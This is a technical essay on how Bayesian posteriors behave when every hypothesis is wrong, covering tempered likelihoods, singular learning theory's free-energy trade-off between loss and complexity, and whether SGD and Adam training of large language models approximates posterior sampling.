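In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. As Shalizi (2009) summarizes the result in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, this set contains the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source. That divergence is a hypothesis's population loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on the same source, so the carrier contains the hypotheses with the lowest population loss. With enough data, the posterior therefore discards any hypothesis with a higher loss, however small the difference. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much larger families of hypotheses in *Misspecification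 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

These theorems assume independent data, which text is not. Shalizi replaced independence with the weaker requirement that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation converges, plus some conditions on the prior. His running example is a source of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. Every hypothesis in his set predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of earlier symbols, as a language model with a limited context window does, so none can track an arbitrarily long block, and all are wrong. The posterior still moves toward the hypotheses whose divergence from the source grows most slowly.

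So the long-run theory supports the argument from tiny gaps, but only with well over (σ/ΔL)² tokens, which is 10^14 for σ = 0.01 and a gap of 10^-9. Berk also found that the carrier may contain more than one hypothesis, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed division among them. Shalizi (2009) constructed an especially awkward case in a blog post, *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*. The data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centered on −1 and +1. The learner considers two hypotheses, that all the data come from one curve or that all come from the other, and gives each a probability of one half. Before it sees any data, its prediction is the average of the two, which matches the true distribution exactly. As observations arrive, the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift, and the learner swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis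 and the other. Shalizi thinks working statisticians would avoid this mistake by checking the fitted model against the data and seeing that it looks nothing like them, but he argues that this check is not part of formal Bayesian updating.

### Dependent tokens and repeated text

The spread of σ√n assumed that the differences d are independent. In real text they tend to be correlated, because a hypothesis that is slightly better at legal prose will be slightly better throughout a contract. Suppose that each document is 1,000 tokens long and that either A or B, at random, is better by 0.001 nats on every token in it. Each document then moves the total up or down by 1 nat, and fifteen billion documents produce a spread of about 122,000 nats. If the differences varied independently from token to token, the spread would be about 3,900 nats.

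Duplicated text has a similar effect. If every passage appears ten times, and the model can't condition on the other copies, each difference counts ten times while the number of separate passages falls by a factor of ten. The drift stays the same and the spread grows by √10. With σ = 0.01 and a gap of 10^-9, the chance that the worse hypothesis wins rises from 35% to 45%. The effective sample size is 1.5×10^12 tokens instead of 1.5×10^13.

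Dependence between tokens can't fully explain misleading odds. If B is true, including in how it predicts each token from the earlier ones, the 1/K limit holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Yang and Zhu also doubted that dependence explained the suspicious evolutionary trees. Positions in non-coding DNA probably evolve more independently than positions in genes, yet the non-coding positions tend to give more extreme probabilities.

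Dependence and duplication don't change the formula for the odds, which uses the empirical loss regardless of what produced it. A learner that followed the posterior would still give very little weight to hypotheses with even slightly higher loss on its own dataset. But dependence and duplication make it harder to predict from the gap in population loss which hypothesis that dataset will favor.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

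When each passage appears ten times, raising the likelihood to the power 1/10 makes every passage count once. Statisticians have proposed the same kind of correction for misspecified models. The modified posterior is proportional to prior × likelihood^η, where η is between 0 and 1. The factor exp(−nΔL) becomes exp(−ηnΔL), so the effective number of data points is ηn.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested a version called SafeBayes, which learns η from the data. In their main experiment, the task was to predict a number from up to 50 variables, of which only four mattered. About half the data points were ordinary and noisy, and the rest had every value at exactly zero, but all the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The zero points led standard Bayesian inference to prefer needlessly complex models that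 predicted badly. It needed far more data to recover, and the amount grew with the number of superfluous variables.

The cause was what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The posterior spread its weight over many poor models whose average assigned the data a higher probability than the best single model did. SafeBayes avoids rewarding this by using the expected loss of one model drawn at random from the posterior. For each candidate value of η, it goes through the data in order, computes this loss at every point from the current posterior, and adds up the results. It picks the η with the lowest total. In their experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong, and almost as well when one of them was right.

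In an earlier technical report with the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) noted that standard Bayes is fine for anyone interested only in log-loss, the loss used in pretraining. This applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but developers deploy one set of weights, which is closer to the single random draw that SafeBayes scores.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derived a power of the likelihood in a different way. They judge a hypothesis by how probable it makes data close to those observed, whereas standard Bayes uses the probability of exactly the observed data. They assume that some small corruption separates the observations from anything the model describes. They measure closeness as a divergence in nats per data point, and the user supplies its typical size, 1/α. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately the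 ordinary one with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + n/α), where n is the number of data points. The effective number of data points is then 1/(1/n + 1/α), which is close to n in small datasets and never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a laboratory test of whether a coin is fair, in which sloppy recording might shift the share of heads by about 2 percentage points. That tolerance corresponds to α = 1,250. When the recorded share is 51%, standard Bayes eventually rejects fairness with complete confidence, while the coarsened posterior still favors it however long the experiment runs. When the share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, both reject it. Miller and Dunson extend the method to sequences by raising each conditional probability to the same power, though part of that derivation is heuristic.

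With trillions of tokens, the two methods have very different consequences. The table shows the effect of several powers on a gap of 10^-9 with σ = 0.01.

| Method | Effective number of tokens | Drift (nats) | Spread (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 1.5×10^13 | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| SafeBayes, η = 0.4 | 6×10^12 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| SafeBayes, η = 1/256 | 5.9×10^10 | 59 | 150 |
| Coarsened, typical misfit of 10^-6 nats | 10^6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
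| Coarsened, typical misfit of 0.001 nats | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

Grünwald and van Ommen report an η of about 0.4 in one of their examples, and the smallest value they tried was 1/256. Even at 1/256, the drift alone gives odds of around 10^25 to 1, because a fixed fraction of fifteen trillion is still a very large number. Coarsening caps the effective number of tokens, so a gap of 10^-9 nats hardly counts under any tolerance much above a billionth of a nat. Raising the likelihood to a power also shrinks drift and spread by the same factor, so it makes the posterior less confident in the leading hypothesis but doesn't change which hypothesis leads, even if it leads by chance.

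The usual objection is that someone has to choose the power. SafeBayes estimates it from the data, but this requires a separate pass for every candidate value, with a new posterior at each data point. Coarsening needs an estimate of how wrong the hypotheses are, and in one simulation Miller and Dunson admit to cheating by using the known truth to set it. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that users may have to rerun a computationally intensive procedure dozens of times to choose a threshold by rule of thumb. They add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and that it failed in some simple situations in their experiments. Huggins and Miller avoid a power by averaging the posterior over many resampled datasets, but they still have to choose the size of each resample. Their default of n^0.95 would be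 about 3.3×10^12 tokens, and the n^0.75 they suggest for serious misspecification would be about 7.6×10^9.

A better choice of power would not remove the underlying conflict. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, attributes the overconfidence to the factor n in the exponent, but he observes that the same factor lets Bayesian inference detect arbitrarily small differences given enough data. He isn't sure that the paradox needs resolving. Yang and Zhu mention the view that extreme odds are a "user error" that results from leaving the truth off the list of hypotheses. That error is unavoidable for language models, and an analyst who caps the effective sample size decides in advance the smallest gap that can count.

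## Free energy: how complexity offsets a loss gap

The odds so far compare two fixed settings of a network's weights, but a large region of settings that behave alike can have more posterior probability than a smaller region that fits better. A region's posterior probability depends on how well its best settings fit the data and how many others fit nearly as well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) gives a formula for this tradeoff, which offers a way to test the premise that differences in complexity are smaller than n × ΔL.

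### From settings to regions

Let Z(U) be the integral that gives a region U its weight in the posterior, prior times exp(−n × L) summed over its settings, with L the empirical loss. The free energy of the region is

F(U) = −log Z(U)

Since the posterior odds between two regions U and V are the ratio of their integrals,

log posterior odds of U against V = F(V) − F(U)

The region with the lower free energy is more probable, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by e. The name comes from physics, where free energy combines a system's energy with its entropy. Here total loss corresponds to energy and the region's volume to entropy.

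If every setting in a region had the same loss, its free energy would be nL minus the logarithm of its share of the prior. A region with a million times as much of the prior as its rival would get a 13.8-nat advantage from its size, regardless of n. In real networks, the loss varies within a region. As n grows, smaller departures from the best setting substantially reduce the likelihood, so less of the region contributes to its free energy. This contributing part can shrink more slowly in one region than in another, in which case the advantage that region gets from its size grows with n.

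### How fast the room shrinks

In a model with a single parameter w between −1 and 1, a uniform prior, and a loss that exceeds its minimum by w², the factor exp(−n × w²) stays close to 1 while w² is below 1/n and becomes negligible once w² is many times 1/n. The values of w that contribute appreciably therefore fill an interval of length about 2/√n, which is a share 1/√n of the prior. At n = 1.5×10^13, that share is 2.6×10^-7, and its negative logarithm is 15.2 nats, half of log n (30.3).

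With d parameters and an excess loss of w₁² + … + w_d², the integral splits into a product of d such integrals, each of which adds half of log n:

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

Statisticians know this as the Bayesian information criterion and use it to compare models of different sizes. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, part of a series that explains Watanabe's work, applies it to noisy points from a quadratic curve. A cubic fits the points slightly better than a quadratic, with an average loss of 0.9280 against 0.9283, but its extra parameter raises the total from 62.80 to 64.83, so the criterion favors the quadratic.

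The half in d/2 comes from how volume depends on precision. Write V(ε) for the share of the prior on which the loss is within ε of its minimum. For one parameter and a loss of w², V(ε) is √ε, and for a d-dimensional bowl it is proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe showed that for a much wider class of models, which includes many neural networks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ times a power of log(1/ε). Integrating exp(−nε) against a volume of this form gives a result proportional to n^−λ, again apart from logarithmic factors. Taking minus the logarithm gives his formula:

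F ≈ nL + λ log n

The number λ is the learning coefficient. The full formula, as Levine states it, also subtracts (m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number and m − 1 is the power of log n that appears as a factor in the volume. The remainder stays bounded as n grows. Most discussions drop the log log n term because log log n is only 3.4 at fifteen trillion tokens.

### Redundant parameters

For an ordinary minimum, λ is d/2, but it is smaller when some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Levine gives a two-parameter example with an excess loss of a²b², where a and b each range from −1 to 1. This loss is zero wherever a or b is zero, so its minimum is a cross. The settings whose excess loss is below ε form a band around the cross with area proportional to √ε × log(1/ε). So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, while the ordinary bowl a² + b² has λ = 1.

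At ε = 1/n with n = 1.5×10^13, the band around the cross takes up about 4×10^-6 of the square, while the corresponding disc at the bottom of the bowl takes up about 5×10^-14. Although the redundant model has only two parameters, its region is about 80 million times larger at this precision, which lowers its free energy by roughly 18 nats.

Neural networks contain much of this redundancy. If a unit's output has no influence on later layers, the weights that feed the unit can take any value, much as b is free when a is zero. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a simple way to count it. If a network has ten parameters but the loss near some minimum looks like a sum of only eight squares, two parameters are free and λ is 8/2 = 4. Another minimum of the same network might use nine squares or all ten. This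 variation is the main departure from the classical criterion, which assigns every solution in a given network the same complexity penalty, (d/2) log n, and so can't rank solutions by complexity.

The theorem requires the loss to be a real-analytic function (a particular kind of smooth function). It also requires that, near the best settings, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio be at most a constant times its mean. The rule σ² ≈ 2ΔL satisfies this variance condition, but that rule assumes one of the hypotheses is true. The version in *DSLT 2* covers models that can't represent the source exactly, such as language models, but it still assumes the variance condition.

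### The crossover between two solutions

Let V be the region around a solution that fits better and U the region around a simpler one that fits worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to both regions and subtract. With ΔL the amount by which U's loss is higher and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower,

log posterior odds of U against V ≈ Δλ × log n − ΔL × n

The simpler solution has the lower free energy while n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL. Because n grows much faster than log n, the more complex solution eventually has the lower free energy.

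At 1.5×10^13 tokens, one extra unit of λ adds 30.3 nats to the free energy, or 2.0×10^-12 nats per token. The table gives the loss gap at which the better fit exactly offsets its extra complexity.

| Extra λ of the better fit | Equivalent in ordinary parameters | Break-even gap at 10^9 tokens (nats per token) | Break-even gap at 1.5×10^13 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1×10^-8 | 2.0×10^-12 |
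| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.1×10^-5 | 2.0×10^-9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million | 0.021 | 2.0×10^-6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2 billion | 21 | 0.0020 |

These figures considerably weaken the argument from tiny gaps. A gap of 10^-9 nats per token gave odds of 10^6,514 to 1 between two settings, but an extra λ of 494 cancels those odds. About a thousand ordinary parameters contribute that much, in a network that has billions. An argument based on a billionth of a nat therefore requires knowing the complexity of two solutions to within about one part in ten million of the network's size.

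Because λ is at most half the number of parameters, complexity can offset a loss gap of at most 0.008 nats per token in a network with 8 billion parameters, and 0.071 in one with 70 billion. If the formula holds, simplicity therefore cannot make up for a loss that is 0.01 nats per token higher in the smaller network. With only a billion tokens, a difference of a billion in λ would offset a gap of 21 nats per token, which is more than the entire loss of 11.8 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

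The preferred solution changes abruptly as the dataset grows. Suppose the simpler solution is worse by 10^-6 nats per token and its λ is lower by a million. At fifteen trillion tokens, its free energy is lower by 15 million nats. The two free energies are equal at about 31 trillion tokens. At 33 trillion, as many as DeepSeek-AI used for one of its V4 models, the better fit has the lower free energy by nearly 2 million nats. Near the crossover, 14 million additional tokens, less than half of a single K2-Horizon batch, are enough to move the odds from a thousand to one for the simpler solution to a thousand to one against it. The crossover point itself is uncertain because the formula uses empirical losses, which contain sampling noise. With σ = 0.01, the noise typically moves it by about 58 billion tokens, or 0.2%.

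Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a lesson for developers who hope to specify good behavior through training data. Let V be the complicated behavior the developers intended and U a simpler approximation that breaks its rules in rare cases. With enough data, the posterior settles on V, but before then it can settle on U, even though V fits the data best. They think this pattern is likely because human values involve many edge cases that a simpler rule can ignore with little increase in loss. Their formula predicts such a phase but not how long it lasts, which depends on two quantities, Δλ and ΔL, that nobody knows for any such behavior.

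*DSLT 2* shows the crossover in a model with one parameter and two minima, a flatter one with slightly higher loss and a sharper one that fits perfectly. It computes both free energies by numerical integration instead of the asymptotic formula. The flatter minimum held more of the posterior at first, until the sharper one overtook it and stayed ahead. The crossover therefore occurs in at least one case where no terms are neglected. For large networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have to assume that the remaining terms of the two expansions cancel.

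### What λ measures

The exponent λ measures how much more information it takes to specify the parameters more precisely. People often picture it as the width of a basin in the loss landscape, with wide basins winning because they take up more room. Murfet has argued that this is a misreading, because a basin's overall size affects only the bounded remainder. If V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, halving the tolerated excess loss divides the remaining volume by 2^λ, so specifying a setting inside that volume takes λ more bits. An ordinary parameter adds half a bit with each halving, while a free parameter adds none because its value doesn't affect the loss.

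Murfet's reading explains why log n appears. Each time the dataset doubles, the excess loss allowed under the posterior roughly halves, which adds λ bits to the complexity term. A solution with a small λ is favored at large n because refining it takes fewer bits per doubling, even if it started with less of the prior.

It also shows that a Bayesian learner usually doesn't pick the setting with the lowest loss. For an ordinary minimum with d parameters, a setting drawn at random from the posterior typically has a total loss d/2 nats above the lowest available, or half a nat per parameter. With 8 billion ordinary parameters, that is 4 billion nats, or 0.00027 nats per token, which is 270,000 times the billionth of a nat that seemed decisive. A quirk that adds 1,500 nats to the total loss, and that a change in a few parameters would remove, is still very improbable. The 4 billion nats come from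 small independent errors in billions of directions, and correcting any one of them would lower the loss by about half a nat but reduce the log-volume of available settings by about as much.

### Bushnaq's bound

Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity, for data points drawn independently from one source. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, obtained a similar trade-off without either restriction. He considers a network that predicts yes-or-no labels from inputs that may arrive in any order and from any source. The learner starts from a uniform prior over a finite block of weight space, updates by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the average of all settings weighted by the posterior. For any setting w* and any tolerance ε, measured in bits,

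total expected loss of the learner ≤ total expected loss of w* + nε + C

Here C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior probability of the settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

The proof starts from the probability that the learner assigns to all the labels together, which is the average, over the prior, of the probability that each setting assigns to them. Bushnaq keeps only the settings that match w* to within ε. Each of these assigns the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does, and together they hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior. Taking the negative logarithm gives the bound. These steps don't require the labels to be binary, so they also work for tokens.

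C counts the bits needed to locate w* in weight space with precision ε, which makes it a description length. It has the same role as program length in Solomonoff's idealized predictor, and Bushnaq derives the two bounds by the same method. If locating a good setting of an 8-billion-parameter network takes 16 bits per parameter, C is 128 billion bits, or about 0.006 nats per token over fifteen trillion tokens. A Bayesian learner would then predict almost as well as that setting, apart from the tolerance ε, whatever the shape of the loss landscape.

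This closely resembles Watanabe's formula, which in effect lets ε shrink in proportion to 1/n and measures volume by the average loss on the training distribution. To cover data from new sources, Bushnaq has to apply a stricter condition, counting only the settings that agree with w* on every input the learner might meet. He leaves open whether C grows like a constant times log(1/ε), as the analogy with λ suggests. He also doubts that every network architecture favors the same solutions as a prior over programs, so a short program need not be a low-complexity solution for a network.

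The bound is of limited use for the argument from tiny gaps, because it caps the average prediction error but doesn't determine which of two regions holds more of the posterior. It does show that one can trade fit against volume at any n, even with dependent data and without singularities.

### Whether the formula applies to large networks

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact for a fixed network as the data grow without limit. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he calls this "true but boring" for realistic models and gives two reasons why it may have little bearing on them.

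One is dimension, because the formula's remainder stays bounded as n increases but can be enormous when the network is large. Suppose two regions have the same λ, and one is twice as wide along each of a billion ordinary directions. The formula assigns them the same complexity, but their free energies differ by a billion × log 2, or 690 million nats, enough to offset a gap of 4.6×10^-5 nats per token at fifteen trillion tokens. Vaintrob warns that in the worst case, the number of data points needed to make such errors small grows exponentially with the number of parameters. He concedes that worst cases prove little by themselves, since many approximations in physics work far better than their guarantees.

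His other objection is that the redundancy must be exact. Adding a slight slope to the two-parameter example makes the excess loss a²b² + δ(a² + b²), where δ is one millionth. The minimum is now a single point at the bottom of an ordinary bowl, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. The difference becomes visible only when n is well above 1/δ², which is a trillion. With less data, the slope has little effect on the posterior, which behaves as if λ were still 1/2. Real networks are full of such near-redundancies because they approximate functions instead of computing them exactly. Vaintrob expects that for most realistic losses the true limit is close to the classical d/2, and that the apparent simplicity researchers measure at finite n has other causes.

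In the first of his two examples, a network learns to add numbers on a clock face (modular addition). Physicists' methods for systems with many interacting parts give a formula for the network's free energy, and experiments confirm that it is accurate. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights behave like an independent random draw from a fixed distribution, and each neuron adds the same amount of complexity. That amount comes from an integral over the distribution and, unlike λ, need not be a rational number. No single minimum determines the result, and the description holds until the number of data points is exponential in the number of neurons.

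The second example approximates a large weight matrix by the product of two narrow ones, a technique engineers use to reduce the computation needed for training. The exact Bayesian answer depends only on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. SLT gives a clear prediction if all the singular values beyond some point are zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks they tend to decline gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.3 or i^−0.5, so the hundredth is still 10 to 25% of the first. Vaintrob reports that rounding the small ones down to zero gives the wrong free energy, including the wrong dependence on n. He considers this case especially damaging, but he leaves out most of the mathematics and acknowledges that the factorization may be a poor model of learning in general.

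### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob's follow-up, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, examines a network where the theory's assumptions hold exactly. It has one input, 128 hidden units and 256 parameters, and its task is to output zero for every input. The network's output can be written as a sum of increasingly wiggly components. Because the units respond smoothly, the wigglier components are extremely small, and each affects the posterior only once n is large enough to resolve it. At any realistic n, a few of the least wiggly components account for nearly all the complexity.

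Vaintrob predicted that the measured learning coefficient would grow as the square of log n before leveling off at its theoretical value, which would make free energy grow as the cube of log n. Researchers measure the coefficient by sampling settings near a solution, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/log n, and checking how far their total loss exceeds the minimum. Levine explains that this excess is λ log n in the limit. Vaintrob's own measurements grew as the square of log n, as he had predicted, although he cautioned that this kind of sampling is finicky. He estimated that the coefficient would level off only with more data than anyone could ever collect.

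Vaintrob's theoretical value for λ was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on SLT, pointed out that the true value is well below the 64 given in the post, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. In the comments on *Learning zero*, Vaintrob conceded the error but maintained that reaching the limit would still take an astronomical amount of data. Gerraty then questioned how general the example is, because λ doesn't grow with width for two-layer linear networks, or for some networks whose units are zero below a threshold and linear above it. The amount of data required therefore need not grow exponentially in those networks. Vaintrob agreed about the linear case. Large language models often use smooth response functions, as his example does, but they differ from all of these networks in so many other ways that they don't support either side.

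If Vaintrob is right, the formula overstates how complex a solution is at realistic n. But the break-even gaps in the table depend on the difference in complexity between two solutions, so they aren't necessarily too large. At finite n, that difference could be smaller or larger than Δλ × log n, or could even favor the other solution.

### Learning curves

SLT also predicts how fast a Bayesian learner improves with more data. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* treats the expected loss on the next data point as the increase in free energy when n goes up by one. That step adds L to nL and about λ/n to λ log n. The expected loss on new data should therefore exceed its floor, L, by about λ/n, and ten times as much data should cut this excess to a tenth.

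Language models improve much more slowly. Their loss falls as a power law, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as remarkably consistent across model size, dataset size and computing power. For imperfectly trained models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives an exponent of about 1/3. At that rate, ten times as much of the relevant resource cuts the excess loss by a factor of only about 2.2.

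The loss of the Apertus developers' 3-billion-parameter test model seems to have fallen about six times as much as the λ/n rule allows. Since λ is at most 1.5 billion, the rule predicts a fall of at most 0.01 nats over the last 30 to 40% of the model's 100 billion tokens, but the comparison with the baseline implies a fall of about 0.063. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of the run probably accounts for part of the difference, and a trained network is not a Bayesian average, but a sixfold gap is large for these two factors to explain.

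Theorists disagree about where the power laws come from. The usual explanation, as *Neural Scaling Universality* summarizes it, is that the data contain patterns whose importance follows a power law, and that models learn the important ones first. The paper favors mechanisms that don't depend on the data, such as the way a model's output layer approaches very confident predictions. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives an exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/β) for a simplified kind of learner, where s describes the smoothness of the function being learned and β describes how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next. With s = 1/2 and β = 2, the exponent is 0.67. It approaches 1, the value in the λ/n rule, only when the variation falls off so steeply that a few directions contain nearly all of it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* cautions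 that the power-law form may partly reflect the curves researchers chose to fit.

The usual explanation for the observed power laws is compatible with the crossover rule. Suppose text contains a long list of regularities, each of which adds the same amount, Δλ, to λ, and learning the k-th lowers the loss in proportion to k^−1.5. A Bayesian learner adopts a regularity once its total gain exceeds Δλ log n. As n grows, the learner adopts more of the list, and the remaining excess loss falls roughly as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. In this picture λ keeps growing, so the loss doesn't follow the λ/n curve for a fixed solution until the network runs out of regularities or capacity. The power laws are therefore evidence against using a constant λ for a language model in training, but not against the trade-off that determines when each regularity is learned.

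### The trade-off without the formula

Defenders of SLT don't claim that the asymptotic formula must be accurate for large networks. Murfet told Filan that the lower-order terms are unknown, and that "all sorts of shenanigans" could prevent the predicted crossovers even in small systems. He considered the crossovers' relevance to very large models an open question. He guessed that they happen within parts of a network, such as the circuitry for one skill, while the network as a whole improves smoothly. To look for them, his group freezes all the weights outside one component and estimates the learning coefficient of that component alone.

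In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one defender of SLT objects to describing it as a theory of infinite data. He argues that physicists and statisticians routinely apply asymptotic expansions to finite systems, and that only experiments can show where the expansions work. His opponent replies that calculation can also show this, and guesses that networks usually generalize correctly at values of n where the supposedly minor terms are still larger than λ log n. The opponent is most confident of this for very wide networks.

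The available measurements don't show which of them is right. Murfet reported that the sampling method recovers the known λ in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. For language models, he thought the absolute values were probably wrong, but he trusted their changes during training more. Vaintrob also accepts such measurements, and thinks they show how much room a solution has at a particular precision, whether or not a singularity is responsible.

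What the critics reject, then, is the single number λ multiplied by log n. A more general statement doesn't need it. To a good approximation, the free energy of a region is the smallest value, over all tolerances ε, of

n × (L + ε) − log V(ε)

A larger tolerance ε admits a larger volume of parameters V(ε) but allows higher loss, and the posterior concentrates where the sum of the loss and volume terms is lowest. This tradeoff applies to both exact and approximate redundancies, and the sum reduces to Watanabe's formula when V(ε) is a power of ε and n is large enough. Vaintrob accepts that free energy in this sense controls Bayesian learning, and Bushnaq's bound has the same two terms.

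In this general form, a gap of ΔL between two regions decides the outcome only if n × ΔL exceeds the difference in log-volume at the precision the posterior has reached. A bit of log-volume counts as much as a bit of program length, so at fifteen trillion tokens a gap of 10^-9 is again decisive only when the two solutions' complexities differ by less than about 21,600 bits. Nobody has measured the volumes of two competing solutions in a large language model to anything like that accuracy.

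## Whether SGD samples from the posterior

Free energy describes the posterior, but developers train networks with SGD. Those who think free energy still predicts the outcome usually argue that SGD resembles Langevin dynamics, a process from physics that samples from the posterior if it runs long enough and its noise has the right strength.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. With a step size ε and a temperature T, each step changes the weights w by

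Δw = −ε × (gradient of L at w) + √(2εT) × ξ

where ξ is a list of independent random numbers, one per weight, drawn afresh from a standard bell curve. The noise is uniform, meaning that it has the same strength in every direction and at every point.

To see where this process ends up, picture a large crowd of copies of a network that has a single weight, with p(w) the density of copies at w. The slope of the loss carries copies downhill, a flow of −L′(w) × p(w). The noise carries copies from crowded places to emptier ones, a flow of −T × p′(w). The crowd stops changing shape when the two flows cancel:

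T × p′(w) = −L′(w) × p(w)

The slope of log p(w) is therefore −L′(w)/T, so p(w) is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). The same reasoning works for any number of weights, as long as the steps are small.

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−n × L), so the two distributions are identical when T = 1/n, which is 6.7×10^-14 nats for fifteen trillion tokens. (A prior that isn't flat adds a term to the loss, equal to −1/n times the prior's logarithm.) A hotter process behaves like a posterior based on 1/T data points. At T = 10^-9, for example, a loss gap of a billionth of a nat changes the odds by a factor of e, however much text the developers have collected.

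### SGD's temperature

SGD has no separate noise term, but its gradient is noisy because each batch is a small sample. Suppose that a single token's gradient has variance c in each weight. The average over a batch of B independent tokens has variance c/B, and a step with learning rate ε turns this into a random displacement with variance ε²c/B. The random displacement in a Langevin step has variance 2εT. Setting the two equal gives

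T = εc / (2B)

Two papers from 2017 worked out this correspondence. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, identified the "noise scale" εn/B as the quantity that controls SGD's random fluctuations. It is the same temperature up to a constant, expressed in units of total loss instead of average loss. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked which constant learning rate brings SGD's long-run distribution closest to the posterior. Their answer is

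ε = 2B / (n × c)

with c now the variance averaged over all the weights. This is what one gets by setting T = 1/n in the formula above.

With c = 1 and a batch of 1.6×10^7 tokens, about half the size of K2-Horizon's, the matching learning rate is 2.1×10^-6. The table gives the temperature at that rate and at some higher ones.

| Learning rate (c = 1) | Temperature (nats per token) | Equivalent number of data points | Odds from a gap of 10^-9 |
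|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1×10^-6 | 6.7×10^-14 | 1.5×10^13 | 10^6,514 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.1×10^-11 | 3.2×10^10 | 8×10^13 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.1×10^-10 | 3.2×10^9 | 25 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.1×10^-9 | 3.2×10^8 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.1×10^-8 | 3.2×10^7 | 1.03 to 1 |

The formula for T doesn't include the size of the dataset. If the developers double their data and keep the learning rate and batch size the same, SGD runs for twice as many steps at the same temperature. The factor exp(−n × ΔL) from Bayes' rule becomes exp(−ΔL/T), so more text no longer makes the odds more extreme. The complexity penalty also changes, because the posterior at temperature T trades loss against λ as if there were 1/T data points. One extra unit of λ offsets a loss gap of T × log(1/T). In the table's row for a learning rate of 0.1, that is 6×10^-8 nats per token, about 30,000 times the figure at the posterior's own temperature.

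These results assume c = 1, a value chosen for convenience. If c were 10^-6, every temperature in the table would be a million times lower, and the learning rate that matches the posterior would be 2.1. The learning rate and batch size alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a run is hotter or colder than the posterior.

To test whether the noise scale matters in practice, Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on images of handwritten digits and looked for the batch size that gave the best accuracy on new images. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. So the best ratio of learning rate to batch size shrank roughly as 1/n, as the posterior's temperature does. This is suggestive, but a temperature could give good test accuracy without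 SGD sampling from the posterior. Developers of large models also don't choose their settings by this rule.

### One pass through the data

If developers did use the matching learning rate, the learning rate times the n/B steps in a single pass through the data would be 2/c. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, that pass would shrink the weights' distance from the minimum by a factor of e², to about 14% of the original. With c = 1, the posterior is 2.6×10^-7 wide in each direction. Weights that start a distance of 1 away would need between seven and eight passes to get that close, but developers train language models on most of their text only once.

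Mandt and colleagues reached a related limit in a different way. They found that no sampling method that uses batches can produce more than one effectively independent posterior sample per pass through the data. A pretraining run therefore has just enough data for one sample, and only if it uses none of that data to reach the right region.

In practice, developers start with a much higher learning rate, which covers the distance quickly, and then usually lower it. Mandt and colleagues describe three phases in such a process. SGD first searches for a good region, and they think it is hard to say anything general about this phase. It then moves fairly directly toward a minimum. It starts to sample only in the last phase, where the average gradient is small and noise dominates, and this is the phase their theorem covers.

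### Why Adam's learning rates don't compare

Developers mostly train large language models with Adam or similar methods, and Adam's learning rate is in different units from SGD's. Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so doubling the loss function would double every step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of that gradient's square, so the typical step is close to the learning rate whether the gradients are large or tiny.

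When noise makes up most of the gradient, the square root is about √(c/B), and an Adam learning rate α acts on that weight like a plain learning rate of α√(B/c). Putting this into the formula for the temperature gives

T = α√c / (2√B)

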